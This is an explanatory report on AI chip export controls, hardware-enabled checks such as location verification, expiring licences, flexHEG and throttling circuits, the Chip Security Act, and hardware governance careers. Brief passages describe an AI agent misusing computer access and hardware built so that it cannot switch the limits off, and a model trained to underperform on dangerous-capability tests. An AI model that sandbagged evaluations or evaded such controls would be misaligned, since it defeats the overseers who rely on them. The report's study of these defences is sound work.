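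Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was improving its safeguards. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and said that America must win the AI race, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and cloud companies, so it may not know where they all end up, but that doesn't settle whether it had reason to suspect particular buyers. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator wants the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company.

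Senators of both parties took a harder line. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said of chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of harming national security to boost profits, and she also wanted to rein in AI development generally (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott presented the controls as a way to win a race, so support for them doesn't imply support for slowing AI.

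### What hardware experts contribute

A limit on chips works only if it measures what makes them useful. After the October 2023 rules, Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, well under the limit. But its memory delivers 4 trillion bytes a second, more than the H100's 3.35 trillion.

The H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds per token to run a model with 70 billion one-byte weights for a single user, and the H100 needs about 21, so the restricted chip is faster. With 100 users, arithmetic speed becomes the limit for the H20, which needs about 47 milliseconds per step, while the H100 still needs about 21. The rule held back training and large-scale service but allowed a chip that was very good at some kinds of inference. Someone who understands memory bandwidth could have pointed out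 this problem before the rule came into force. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, but it reversed that decision within months.

Hardware experts also trace where chips come from. In 2024 engineers at TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a die made by TSMC, which was not supposed to supply Huawei. Finding smuggled chips after a sale is harder because investigators have to follow resellers, shell companies and server shipments. It would be easier if chips could report their location.

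Estimating how many chips a country has takes similar knowledge. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on and around each building, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use. They excluded buildings with little cooling, since AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones. At the others, signs such as water vapour and blurred fan blades showed that the machines were running.

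They inferred which chips the buildings contained from Huawei's sales at the time, and put the total at about 113,000. That is equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. If officials cannot tell whether a data centre has 36,000 or 141,000 H100-equivalents, they will struggle to notice a few thousand smuggled chips or to check whether another country is keeping to an agreed limit.

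## Checks and limits built into chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its enclosure that reports, proves or limits how people use the chip. Officials who study satellite images of a data centre have to infer which chips it contains. They would have to guess less if each chip could prove where it is and what it has computed. Engineers can build such features, but the features lower the risk from AI only if a government, a company or a group of states sets rules that rely on them.

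Most of these mechanisms depend on digital signatures. The chipmaker stores a secret number, called a private key, in each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed them. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key. Nvidia's H100 already contains keys of this kind, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or limit computing power.

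### Checking where a chip is

Location verification by signal delay uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A landmark server, a trusted computer whose position is known, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

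maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the signal covered at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometres, but only the 600-kilometre limit is certain.

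A slow reply proves much less about where the chip is. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be 4,500 kilometres away, or it could be nearby on a busy network. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its reply also adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance. But extra delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a smuggler cannot use it to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. If several servers check the same chip, it must be within the maximum distance calculated for each server.

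The test locates the chip's private key rather than the chip itself. Someone who extracted the key could answer from another device, so the result is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think tank proposal, found that software alone could verify chips' locations cheaply in the near future. According to Ansari, the proposal estimated that several dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, is less optimistic, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and concluding that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET would combine the signals with physical inspections, which may explain part of the difference.

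In CSET's plan, an independent organisation certified by BIS, the US export control agency, runs the servers. A single body keeps track of where each chip should be, even after several resales. A failed check gives investigators a lead, and an inspector then has to find out what happened.

Such leads could help uncover smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Regular location checks would probably have shown that the chips had left India or stopped replying.

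A chip that is switched off cannot reply, however, so the method cannot locate chips in transit or storage. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that a chip's location means little unless one also knows who is using it. A GPU in Singapore could serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad could all pass a location check. The method can therefore help enforce the rules on shipping chips, but not those on renting them.

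### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence keeps working only while someone renews its permission. The chip sends a random number to the licence issuer, which could be the manufacturer, a regulator or several governments. The issuer checks its conditions, for example that the chip is in an approved country, and returns a signed licence containing the number. The chip checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which shrinks as it computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

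A chip would stop working automatically when its licence expired, whereas a location check has no automatic effect. If licences lasted three months, a smuggled chip would stop within three months of its last renewal. But a failure at the issuer could also stop chips that nobody had misused.

Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. An unlicensed cluster of 100,000 H100s would have the computing power of 1,000 licensed ones. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the idea has a commercial precedent.

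A more demanding design spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would need 400 million in total, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against known kinds of attack. Even if each circuit needed twice as many, the circuits would use only about 1% of the chip's transistors. The harder problem is making them secure while the chip is in its owner's physical possession.

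### Signed records of what a chip has run

Developers could also use signatures to prove how they trained a model. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which the chip's built-in software regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights. The software calculates a hash of each snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. An inspector receives the hashes during training, so the developer cannot invent a different training history later.

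To check the record, the developer gives some of the snapshots, and the data used between them, to a computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster repeats that part of the training. If the result matches the next snapshot, the record is probably genuine.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer runs a secret project on 1% of its chips, and any one of those chips' logs would reveal the project. A random sample of 300 chips then has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), whether the developer owns 10,000 chips or a million. Inspectors would need a complete list of the developer's chips, because they could not sample a cluster that is missing from the list.

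Trusted execution environments could keep more of the model secret. These are sealed parts of a processor that protect code and data even from the machine's owner. A developer could use one to prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular score, without showing anyone the model. The H100 has one, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that Nvidia's version did not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, such as training a leading model.

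### Limits on links between chips

A fourth approach lets chips work at full speed in small groups but makes it hard to join them into a large training cluster. One proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, would limit communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second. Nvidia's fast link carries 900 gigabytes a second, so sending the same data would take at least 900 times as long. A company could still use a group of chips to serve a model to its customers.

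New training methods are making limits on the bandwidth between chips less effective. Developers have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections by letting distant groups of chips work independently for long periods. In one project, the groups exchanged results only every 38 minutes. In that time, a link of 1 gigabyte a second can carry 2,280 gigabytes, more than twice the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A limit that looks strict today could soon prevent very little training, though it is still unclear whether these methods can produce models as good as the best ones trained in one place.

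### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose flexHEG, a single system that could support most of these checks. A flexHEG device combines an AI chip with a second processor inside a secure enclosure. The British government's research funding agency ARIA commissioned the work.

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all data and instructions that enter or leave the chip, as well as part of the chip's internal state, and it encrypts and signs what goes out. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open source, so that rival states can inspect it for hidden functions. The states would also have to monitor manufacturing, because a factory could secretly change the design.

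The enclosure surrounds both processors and all of the chip's memory. If it detects tampering, it erases the secrets inside, including the private key, so the device can no longer sign claims. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The system that does this is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The rules are software on the guarantee processor. An owner could install no restrictions and use the device only to prove claims. Or the processor could enforce a rule, such as blocking training above a certain size unless the developer includes particular safety measures. The chip's owner might be able to change the rules, or they could change only if a group of states agreed. To make sure changes reach every device, the processor could block any chip that had gone three months without an update.

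Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that an enclosure only needs to show visible traces of tampering if the goal is to prove what chips did in the past. To back a promise about future use, the enclosure must disable the chip when someone tampers with it. Otherwise a state could sign an agreement, break open the devices a year later and use the chips freely.

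Petrie and Aarne aim to add no more than about 1 to 2% to the cost of a data centre, or 5% if regulation requires the devices. For the $32 billion Stargate site in Abilene, 1 to 2% would be $320 to 640 million. Nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet these goals.

### What states could prove to each other

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. During training, each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations. The processors exchange encrypted, signed records, add up the operations without counting any twice, and produce a signed statement that the total is below the limit. The other state can verify the statement without learning the exact total or anything about the model's design. To prove that no other model exceeded the limit, the processors must also account for the chips' remaining operations, since unexplained ones could have gone into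 a secret training run.

The same method could support other agreements:

| What a state wants to prove | What the devices would provide | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Its chips are in agreed regions | Signed replies to landmark servers | Exact addresses |
| A model scores below a limit on a test of dangerous abilities | A signed record of the test and its outcome | The model's weights and answers |
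| A civilian model runs only in known civilian data centres | Weights that only approved devices can decrypt | The weights themselves |
| Nobody starts a very large training run alone | A lock that opens only with several states' signatures | Details of the model |

Tests of dangerous abilities are the weakest of these. A developer could train a model to do badly on purpose, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Proving that a developer had not done this might require inspecting the training so closely that little about it would stay secret.

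A limit on computing power is easier to check, but it allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start. FlexHEG would let states lower the limit by updating the devices, provided they could agree on the new figure.

The devices also provide no information about chips outside the system, so states would still need inspections, sales records and measurements of electricity use to find those chips. FlexHEG would let states trust one another's promises about known chips without fully inspecting one another's most valuable AI models.

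### Slowing a chip without switching it off

Stopping a chip completely would also stop any harmless work on it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that slow AI by restricting how quickly a GPU moves data. They are more concerned with an AI agent that misuses its access to a computer than with smugglers. Because the circuits have no connection to software, the agent could not turn them off.

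A language model first reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. Ma and Forzani found that these two stages are sensitive to different restrictions. The table shows how much speed the simulated GPU lost when they cut each resource to an eighth or made its delay eight times as long. L2 cache is fast memory that the whole chip shares, while "shared memory" is a smaller store inside each of its cores.

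| Restriction | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while writing | Extra one-bit storage circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer shared-memory accesses | 63% | 17% | none |

With an 80% loss of speed, the same work takes five times as long. The answers would be no worse, but people would have more time to notice a problem and intervene. An agent could maintain its speed only by switching to a weaker model or finding more chips.

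The extra circuits need very few transistors compared with the tens of billions in a modern GPU, and the restrictions take effect quickly. Performance settled within about 5,000 clock cycles when Ma and Forzani restricted shared memory, and within 80,000 when they shrank the cache. At the simulated chip's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an arithmetic error.

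The three L2 restrictions had much less effect on six ordinary GPU programs, such as scientific calculations and graphics. Limiting shared memory slowed one of these programs considerably. By comparison, switching off some of the GPU's cores slowed nearly everything.

These results come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, and nobody has built the circuits into a chip. The design could make a response to a misbehaving AI less disruptive, but Ma and Forzani leave open the harder problem of how to detect the misbehavior, as well as who may give the signal to slow the AI down.

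### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Deployable" mechanisms exist as products or working prototypes. "Near-term" ones need more engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that need research and development (R&D) are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Some get two ratings because a simple version is easier to build than a secure one.

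| Purpose | Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud companies' usage records | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Software that recognises AI training | Deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
| Monitoring | Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Monitoring | Measuring electricity use | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Monitoring | Counting operations on the chip | R&D |
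| Monitoring | Location tracking | Near-term in software; R&D in secure hardware |
| Monitoring | Chip registry and trade data | Near-term for a registry; deployable for trade data |
| Verification | Trusted execution environments | R&D |
| Verification | Proof of training | R&D |
| Verification | FlexHEG claims | R&D |
| Verification | Licence checks by a secure processor | Near-term with commercial security; R&D against states |
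| Verification | Training that needs several parties' approval | Speculative |
| Verification | Physical inspection | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Refusing cloud access | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Limits on links | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Enforcement | Off-switches in hardware | R&D |
| Enforcement | Remote slowdown or shutdown | R&D technically; speculative politically |
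| Enforcement | Export controls | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Licences for large training runs | Deployable as reporting; R&D in hardware |
| Enforcement | Controls on chipmaking equipment | Deployable in part; near-term in full |

Nine of the 20 mechanisms have a version that could be deployed now, and these rely on records, meters, inspectors and existing law rather than new chip features. The mechanisms that would be most useful for checking compliance with an international treaty, such as counting operations on the chip, still need years of research.

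A mechanism can also be rated deployable without working well enough for a treaty. Software that recognises AI training was right 95% of the time across ten model designs. At that rate, it would make about 500 mistakes if a cloud company ran 10,000 jobs. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work.

### What exists in December 2026

Location software is the most advanced of the new checks. Nvidia introduced one such tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the tool estimates a chip's location from signal delays and data about the server.

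On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had sold by late 2025. The requirement will raise that share, but customers who buy chips through other channels can still avoid the tool.

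The other mechanisms are further from use. Trusted execution environments are commercial products, but companies designed them to protect data in the cloud, and they offer much less protection against someone who can take the chip apart. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are working on trustworthy records of how a developer trained a model. The complete FlexHEG system and on-chip link limits are still proposals, and the throttling circuits exist only in simulation. ARIA funds some of the early research with public money, and Princeton University helped fund the throttling work.

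### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some of these checks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require exporters to protect advanced AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" and to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with them.

On 8 December 2026 the House's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

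The Act may not change the chips much. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would let the Commerce Department choose among software, hardware and regular inspections of the buyer's premises. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques already feasible when the Act became law. Rehman objects that inspections announced in advance give the owner time to move chips, and wants surprise visits.

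The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable, since Nvidia already values location checks enough to require them from some customers.

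### Why new chips take years to matter

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would replace the old ones in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034.

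The delay also depends on how fast companies buy chips. Suppose every AI chip sold from January 2028 had a new security feature. If companies kept adding 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, chips with the feature would make up 60% of the world's total after one year and 84% after two. If companies instead added the same amount every year as in 2025, the shares would be 22% and 36%. Slowing the growth of computing power therefore slows the spread of better safeguards. Safety engineers thus have a reason to add features before a slowdown, and relying on a future generation of chips is riskier if a slowdown is likely.

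Engineers can add checks and limits sooner by updating existing chips. New software can reach these chips quickly, but it depends on the security they already have. New firmware, the basic software built into a device, is harder to replace once installed, but installing it usually requires the manufacturer's cooperation.

Another option is to attach a guarantee processor to chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne suggest building it into the network card, which handles the data that servers exchange. An outside company might be able to make such a card without redesigning the AI chip. But a separate part is easier to disconnect, so it would need a secure enclosure.

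### Security flaws, surveillance and abuse

Nvidia's main objection to remote controls is that hackers could use them too. It says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The concern is reasonable, because one flaw in a widely used shutdown mechanism could disable a large share of the world's AI chips. Intel designed its trusted execution environments for security, and they still had repeated security problems.

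This argument is weaker against location checks, which don't need the power to switch anything off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, claims that the Act forbids kill switches. The passage it quotes says only that nothing in the Act requires them, so a later rule or another law could still require them.

Ansari argues that security does not need to be perfect. A business that wants to avoid a rule will comply if cheating costs more. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the security on one chip, but doing so for thousands would be very expensive and would probably leave traces. A more serious danger is that a state could alter the chips during manufacture. Inspectors could take some chips apart to check, but a small change among billions of transistors would be hard to find.

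Any system that shows how people use chips can also expose trade secrets or help a government watch its critics. Encryption and summary statements limit what inspectors learn, but also how much inspectors can verify. Location checks reveal much less than detailed records of workloads do.

Governments could also abuse the power to stop chips. If the United States alone issued licences, it could shut down another country's data centres in a trade dispute. Petrie and colleagues propose letting a group of states share this power, so that no state could use it alone. That would make abuse harder, but the group would have to agree on who belongs to it and what happens if a member stops responding. Nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. These unresolved questions give people who fear concentration of power a strong reason to develop ways of proving claims before ways of switching chips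 off.

### Whether buyers would turn elsewhere

Customers may avoid chips that a foreign government can track or disable. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against adding tracking features, according to the website Vietnam Star, and buyers in other countries may share their concerns. If buyers switched to suppliers whose chips lack such features, American companies would lose sales and the United States would know less about where the world's AI chips are.

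For now, few buyers have a good alternative to Nvidia's chips, because Huawei produces far less computing power and China needs Huawei's chips itself. Location checks could even increase sales if they made the US government more willing to approve exports to countries where it fears smuggling.

The objection becomes stronger with time. Ansari warns that chip-based controls work only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that the most ambitious mechanisms may not be ready before this changes. Huawei is unlikely to catch up before 2030, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that new security hardware might not be in most chips used for frontier AI until the early 2030s. Checks that work on existing chips are therefore a safer choice for enforcing American export rules.

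An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and China would have little reason to trust a secret American design. An open design that both countries could inspect and attach to their own chips would have a better chance of being accepted, which is a good reason to fund research on flexHEG even if American law never requires it.

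## The kinds of hardware work a person can do

"Working on AI hardware" can mean designing a faster chip, running a memory factory or helping a government find smuggled GPUs. These jobs draw on similar knowledge, but some bring powerful AI sooner and others help people control it. Some also take much longer to enter than others, which matters if AI could transform the world within a few years.

### Designing faster chips

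A chip architect decides how much of a chip to devote to arithmetic, memory and links. Other engineers turn that plan into circuits, look for mistakes before manufacture, or write the kernels that run AI models on the finished chip. Employers typically require a bachelor's degree in computer engineering, and a master's can help, according to *AI hardware*, a 2023 career review by Erich Grunewald for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers.

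This work raises risk by making computing power cheaper, which brings powerful AI sooner. The size of this effect depends partly on the job. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will have taken about two and a half years from project start to first use, so an engineer who joins a new design now will affect AI from about 2029. A better kernel runs on chips that companies already own, so it speeds up AI as soon as engineers install it.

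Chip designers could also lower risk by adding protected keys or other security features. But an engineer whose job is to make matrix units faster usually has no say in whether the company adds these features.

### Manufacturing and supply

Process engineers at companies such as TSMC and SK Hynix run the machines that make chips and try to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. They usually have a degree in electrical, chemical or materials engineering. Their effect on the world's computing power depends on which input is scarce. While memory is the bottleneck, a good engineer at a memory fab may speed up AI more than an equally good one at a logic fab.

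Other people in the supply chain buy components, sell finished servers and check that customers may legally have them. They are well placed to notice suspicious orders, such as a pharmaceutical company asking for thousands of AI chips. Catching smugglers reduces AI risk if export controls reduce it, but whether they do is disputed.

### Chip teams at AI developers

Google and OpenAI design chips for their own models. Their engineers can find out what kinds of models the company plans to build and design the chip to suit those models. These teams probably want experienced people. OpenAI's team finished the Jalapeño design about 16 months after the company began hiring, which left little time to train beginners.

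Most of the benefit goes to one developer. Someone who thinks that developer is more careful than its rivals may see this as a reason to join, but a developer that pulls ahead also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The case is clearer for engineers who protect a model's weights from theft. The blog Cold Takes lists information security at AI companies among especially valuable jobs and suggests that people without security expertise could start in junior roles.

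### Hardware security

Security engineers design the parts of a chip that store keys, detect tampering and sign records. Others attack these parts to find weaknesses before criminals or foreign states do. The work takes knowledge of cryptography and chip design, and usually some years of practice.

Much work remains to be done. Ansari writes that most of the mechanisms in policy proposals have received little engineering analysis. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses licences that chips could check without an internet connection, and lists several areas that need more research before such mechanisms would work well.

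A security engineer could lower risk by giving states a way to check each other's promises about AI, but could also raise it by building a remote shutdown that hackers can use or a monitoring system that helps a government watch its critics. Looking for flaws in proposed mechanisms seems useful whether or not one supports them. If a location check is easy to fool, supporters of export controls need to know before they rely on it, and opponents gain a good argument against requiring it.

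### Forecasting computing power

Forecasters estimate how many AI chips exist, who uses them and how quickly they are improving. Much of this work is interpreting incomplete figures. To estimate OpenAI's computing power in *AI Chip Users Documentation*, for example, Epoch AI had to judge whether the gigawatts OpenAI disclosed covered whole buildings or only computing equipment. Someone who has planned a data centre can judge this better than a statistician.

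Cold Takes says forecasters need a strong track record but can work part-time. Good forecasts help governments set limits at sensible levels and prepare for more capable AI. They can also raise risk a little, since a credible forecast of rapid progress may attract investors or persuade a government that it is in a race.

### Policy research and government service

Policy researchers work out which rules would be effective and write proposals for officials. They need technical knowledge to assess rules like the American ones on the H20 chip, which limited its arithmetic speed but not its memory bandwidth. 80,000 Hours lists several Washington think tanks that employ people in this field, including CSET, CSIS and RAND. People with hardware experience can enter through a fellowship or as research assistants, and some move directly into senior posts.

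Government officials write the final rules, decide on licences and investigate violations. 80,000 Hours was unsure in 2023 whether the US government would want to hire AI hardware experts directly. The government has more reason to hire them now. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, Commerce Department officials will have to choose how to protect exported chips, and to choose well they will need to know what each method can do.

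Cold Takes warns that jobs in government and at think tanks that advise it probably take a long time to have an impact. That could change quickly when a law sets a deadline. A bad policy can also do a lot of harm, because rules that restrict access to chips may worsen international tensions or concentrate power in a few companies.

### Part-time advice

An engineer can also keep a job in industry and answer questions from researchers and officials. This requires no new qualification, but the engineer must know the policy debate well enough to see which technical details matter. During debate over the Chip Security Act, the chip industry publicly expressed doubts about location checks that contradicted what Nvidia had reportedly said in private. An engineer with no stake in the outcome could have explained to Congress which was right.

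Few engineers at chip companies are so independent. An Nvidia employee has to protect the company's secrets and may own shares that would fall if exports became harder. Former employees and academics are freer to speak, but their knowledge goes out of date.

### What 80,000 Hours recommended in 2023

The review recommends this work most strongly to people who already have hardware expertise and are willing to move into AI governance and policy. It also encourages people with the right background and a strong personal fit to gain this expertise, because it could be useful later. It warns that the path would suit few people and that there is "a real possibility of causing harm in this field".

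80,000 Hours' advice depends on how much experience a person has. Experts can apply for fellowships and policy jobs now. People with a relevant degree but no work experience might first work in industry or perhaps academia, and the most useful experience is likely to come from working directly on AI chips at a company like Nvidia. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether hardware is the best focus for people with neither a relevant degree nor work experience.

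The review treats jobs in industry and academia mainly as a way to build career capital, meaning skills, connections and credentials that help a person do more good later. It says such work "could unintentionally speed up AI progress". But it also says some work inside companies can be useful, such as safety projects and contact with policymakers, and that some of the highest-impact jobs may be at AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

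Grunewald worked at IAPS, a think tank that studies compute governance. According to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*, he wrote the review as a contractor but built on his work there. The review discloses this connection. IAPS could benefit if more hardware experts entered its field, but the review's advice is cautious enough that this interest doesn't seem to have distorted it much.

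### How many people do this work

80,000 Hours estimates that in mid-2023 the equivalent of about 3 to 12 full-time workers were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and about 10 to 20 were working on other parts of compute governance. These figures exclude support staff and cover only people who wanted to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Grunewald, who made the estimates, asked around, counted the people he knew of and raised the upper end to allow for those he had missed.

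The researchers he spoke to saw a strong need for hardware experts, but he could not say how many more the field needed or whether the need would last five years. Some hardware topics had no expert among people working on existential risk, so a single specialist could add a lot.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. The field has probably grown, because governments and think tanks have since produced many more rules, estimates and designs for secure chips. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates the size of a much wider group in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people work full-time on the risk of losing control of AI, compared with perhaps 100,000 to a million who work on making AI more capable.

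There is also little information on how many hardware jobs are open. Todd's main example of a shortage is METR, which measures what AI systems can do. It has about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two each quarter, according to a summary of another interview with Todd by Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. METR's shortage suggests demand for good engineers in AI safety, though not for chip specialists in particular.

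Outsiders may find the field hard to judge even after a lot of reading. Around the start of 2021, a graduate student in a field close to quantum computing hardware spent about 100 hours studying this career path. The student first thought another expert would hardly improve forecasts of computing costs, because a detailed forecast already existed. A researcher who made such forecasts disagreed, saying that the existing one relied on the sale price of chips and left out power, networking and data centres, and that people who knew about these rarely had time to help.

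The student did not know whether ordinary research on hardware security would help with agreements about AI, or whether a university post would give them more influence than a job in industry or government. They planned to gather evidence in small steps, through an internship, an online course and a reading group on technology policy. In the long term, they planned to do technical research and take government posts for a few years at a time.

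### Starting in industry

Much of the knowledge policy researchers lack is hard to get outside chip companies. Engineers there learn which features delay a design, what a factory can change and which security claims customers believe. Officials may also take a warning about chips more seriously from someone who has designed them, and engineers who leave can keep asking former colleagues questions for years.

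Chip companies also pay well, so engineers can donate. Todd recommends donating as one way to help without changing jobs, and Qureshi names METR as a possible recipient. But METR says its problem is a lack of staff, and The Cognitive Revolution concludes that ambitious projects can currently find plenty of funding. So an engineer with rare and relevant skills can probably help more by doing the work than by funding it, though someone who would dislike policy work, or be bad at it, may do better to donate.

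High pay also makes it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours worries that well-paid jobs with ambiguous or even harmful effects will start to seem more attractive than policy or research. It suggests saving more than usual in case of a later pay cut, donating everything above a set income, and staying close to people who share one's values.

Todd makes a similar point about AI developers that applies equally to Nvidia. He thinks people should question their motives when they conclude that the best way to help the world is to work for a famous, fast-growing company that pays them a lot, because people like to reach that conclusion. He also expects people to become more like their colleagues. He recommends that they have close friends who are willing to object, and that they commit in writing to what would make them reconsider. For example, an engineer who joins Nvidia to prepare for policy work could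 promise a friend to start applying for policy jobs after two years.

### Safety roles inside chip companies

Some people hope to change a company from within. Todd thinks a few safety-minded employees could do a lot, both because the first improvements are often the easiest and because these employees could raise the alarm if things got out of control. But he says most people who disagree with their company's mission last only a couple of years, and he wants anyone who tries this to have a concrete plan.

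An engineer at Nvidia could work on making its location software, Fleet Intelligence, harder to fool, which would affect many chips once foreign cloud companies have to use it. But the engineer would have little influence over who may buy the chips or whether Nvidia supports a new law. Senior managers, who answer to shareholders, make those decisions.

A new kind of safety job will soon exist at Nvidia. On 29 September 2026, Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its safety standards include protections against AI gaining access to systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

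The accord originally set no dates. In December the six companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

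The agreement is about AI models. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the team and the auditor will "monitor model safety", and that the controls should keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The statement does not mention who buys chips or what security features the chips have, which are the main ways Nvidia affects risk. So people who test AI models seem better suited to the new posts than chip designers.

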